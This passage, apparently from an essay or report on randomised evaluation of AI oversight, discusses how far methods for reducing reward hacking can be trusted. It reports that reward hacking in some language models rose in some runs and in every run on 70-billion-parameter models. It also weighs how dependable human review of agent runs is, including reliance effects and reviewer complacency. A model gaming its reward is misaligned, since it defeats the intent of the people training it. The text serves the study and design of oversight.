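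Results varied widely from run to run. The most effective method in the table reduced reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points, but the standard deviation was 28.6, and reward hacking increased in about a fifth of the runs. Some of this variation came from the base models and some from the seeds. A developer that tried the method only once could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking did not fall in any of the ten runs, and it rose by 23 points on average. The runs applied five methods to two models, with one seed for each combination, so they provide much less evidence than ten separate experiments. Africa and Mani call the result exploratory, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a method that works on small models will work on large ones.

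### When oversight becomes permanent

The main objection to randomising runs is that it doesn't measure how teams change once they can count on the method. Suppose a company has 40 violations per 1,000 runs without reviews, and reviews prevent 6 of them. If engineers know every run will be reviewed, they stop making their own checks, which adds 4 violations, so permanent review lowers the rate only to 38. In a trial that reviews a random half of the runs, engineers might relax half as much, which adds 2 violations per 1,000 to both reviewed and unreviewed runs. The rates are then 36 and 42, so the trial finds an effect of 6, three times what the company would gain from permanent review.

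The trial can also underestimate the benefit. Suppose reviewers' comments teach engineers to write safer prompts, which lowers the rate in both groups of runs by 3, to 31 and 37. The difference is still 6, but permanent review would lower the rate by at least 9. The effect of the comments on both groups is a form of interference, and it cancels out of the difference because it is equal in each.

How carefully reviewers work can also change over time. In one group of agents that Jiang and Lysenko studied, one reviewer approved 502 pull requests without asking for a change, so they questioned whether the review was effective. Earlier checks may have caught the bad requests, or the reviewer may have stopped looking closely. A three-month trial with newly trained reviewers cannot show how carefully they will read after two years.

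The best reply is to study the remaining question separately. Once a trial of runs has shown that reviews stop violations, the company can randomise how much teams can rely on them. All 12 teams might start with half their runs reviewed and move to 90 per cent in random order, as in a stepped-wedge roll-out, so that no team loses the method. If the violation rate among a team's unreviewed runs rises after it moves to 90 per cent, its engineers are probably relying on the reviewers.

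With 12 teams, such a study would be unlikely to detect the effect on violations directly. If reliance grows in proportion to the share reviewed, the rate among unreviewed runs would rise only from 42 to 43.6. The stepped-wedge design had a standard error of about 1.5 even with 4,000 usable runs per team per month. Here only the unreviewed runs would be usable, and they would be a small share of the total. The company should therefore also measure behaviour that occurs much more often than violations, such as how many engineers test a prompt before submitting it and how long reviewers spend on each request.

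Another objection is that small models and offline copies may not represent the systems a company deploys, and the reversal in the 70-billion-parameter models makes this hard to dismiss. Africa and Mani recommend testing at the intended scale. This is fairly easy for a review step, because the company can repeat the random assignment on live runs whenever it adopts a new model, provided that every run still gets the required minimum of review. It is much harder for a training step. A company may be able to afford only one or two full-size models per branch, which is too few to measure the spread between training runs, and the spread among smaller models may not predict it well.
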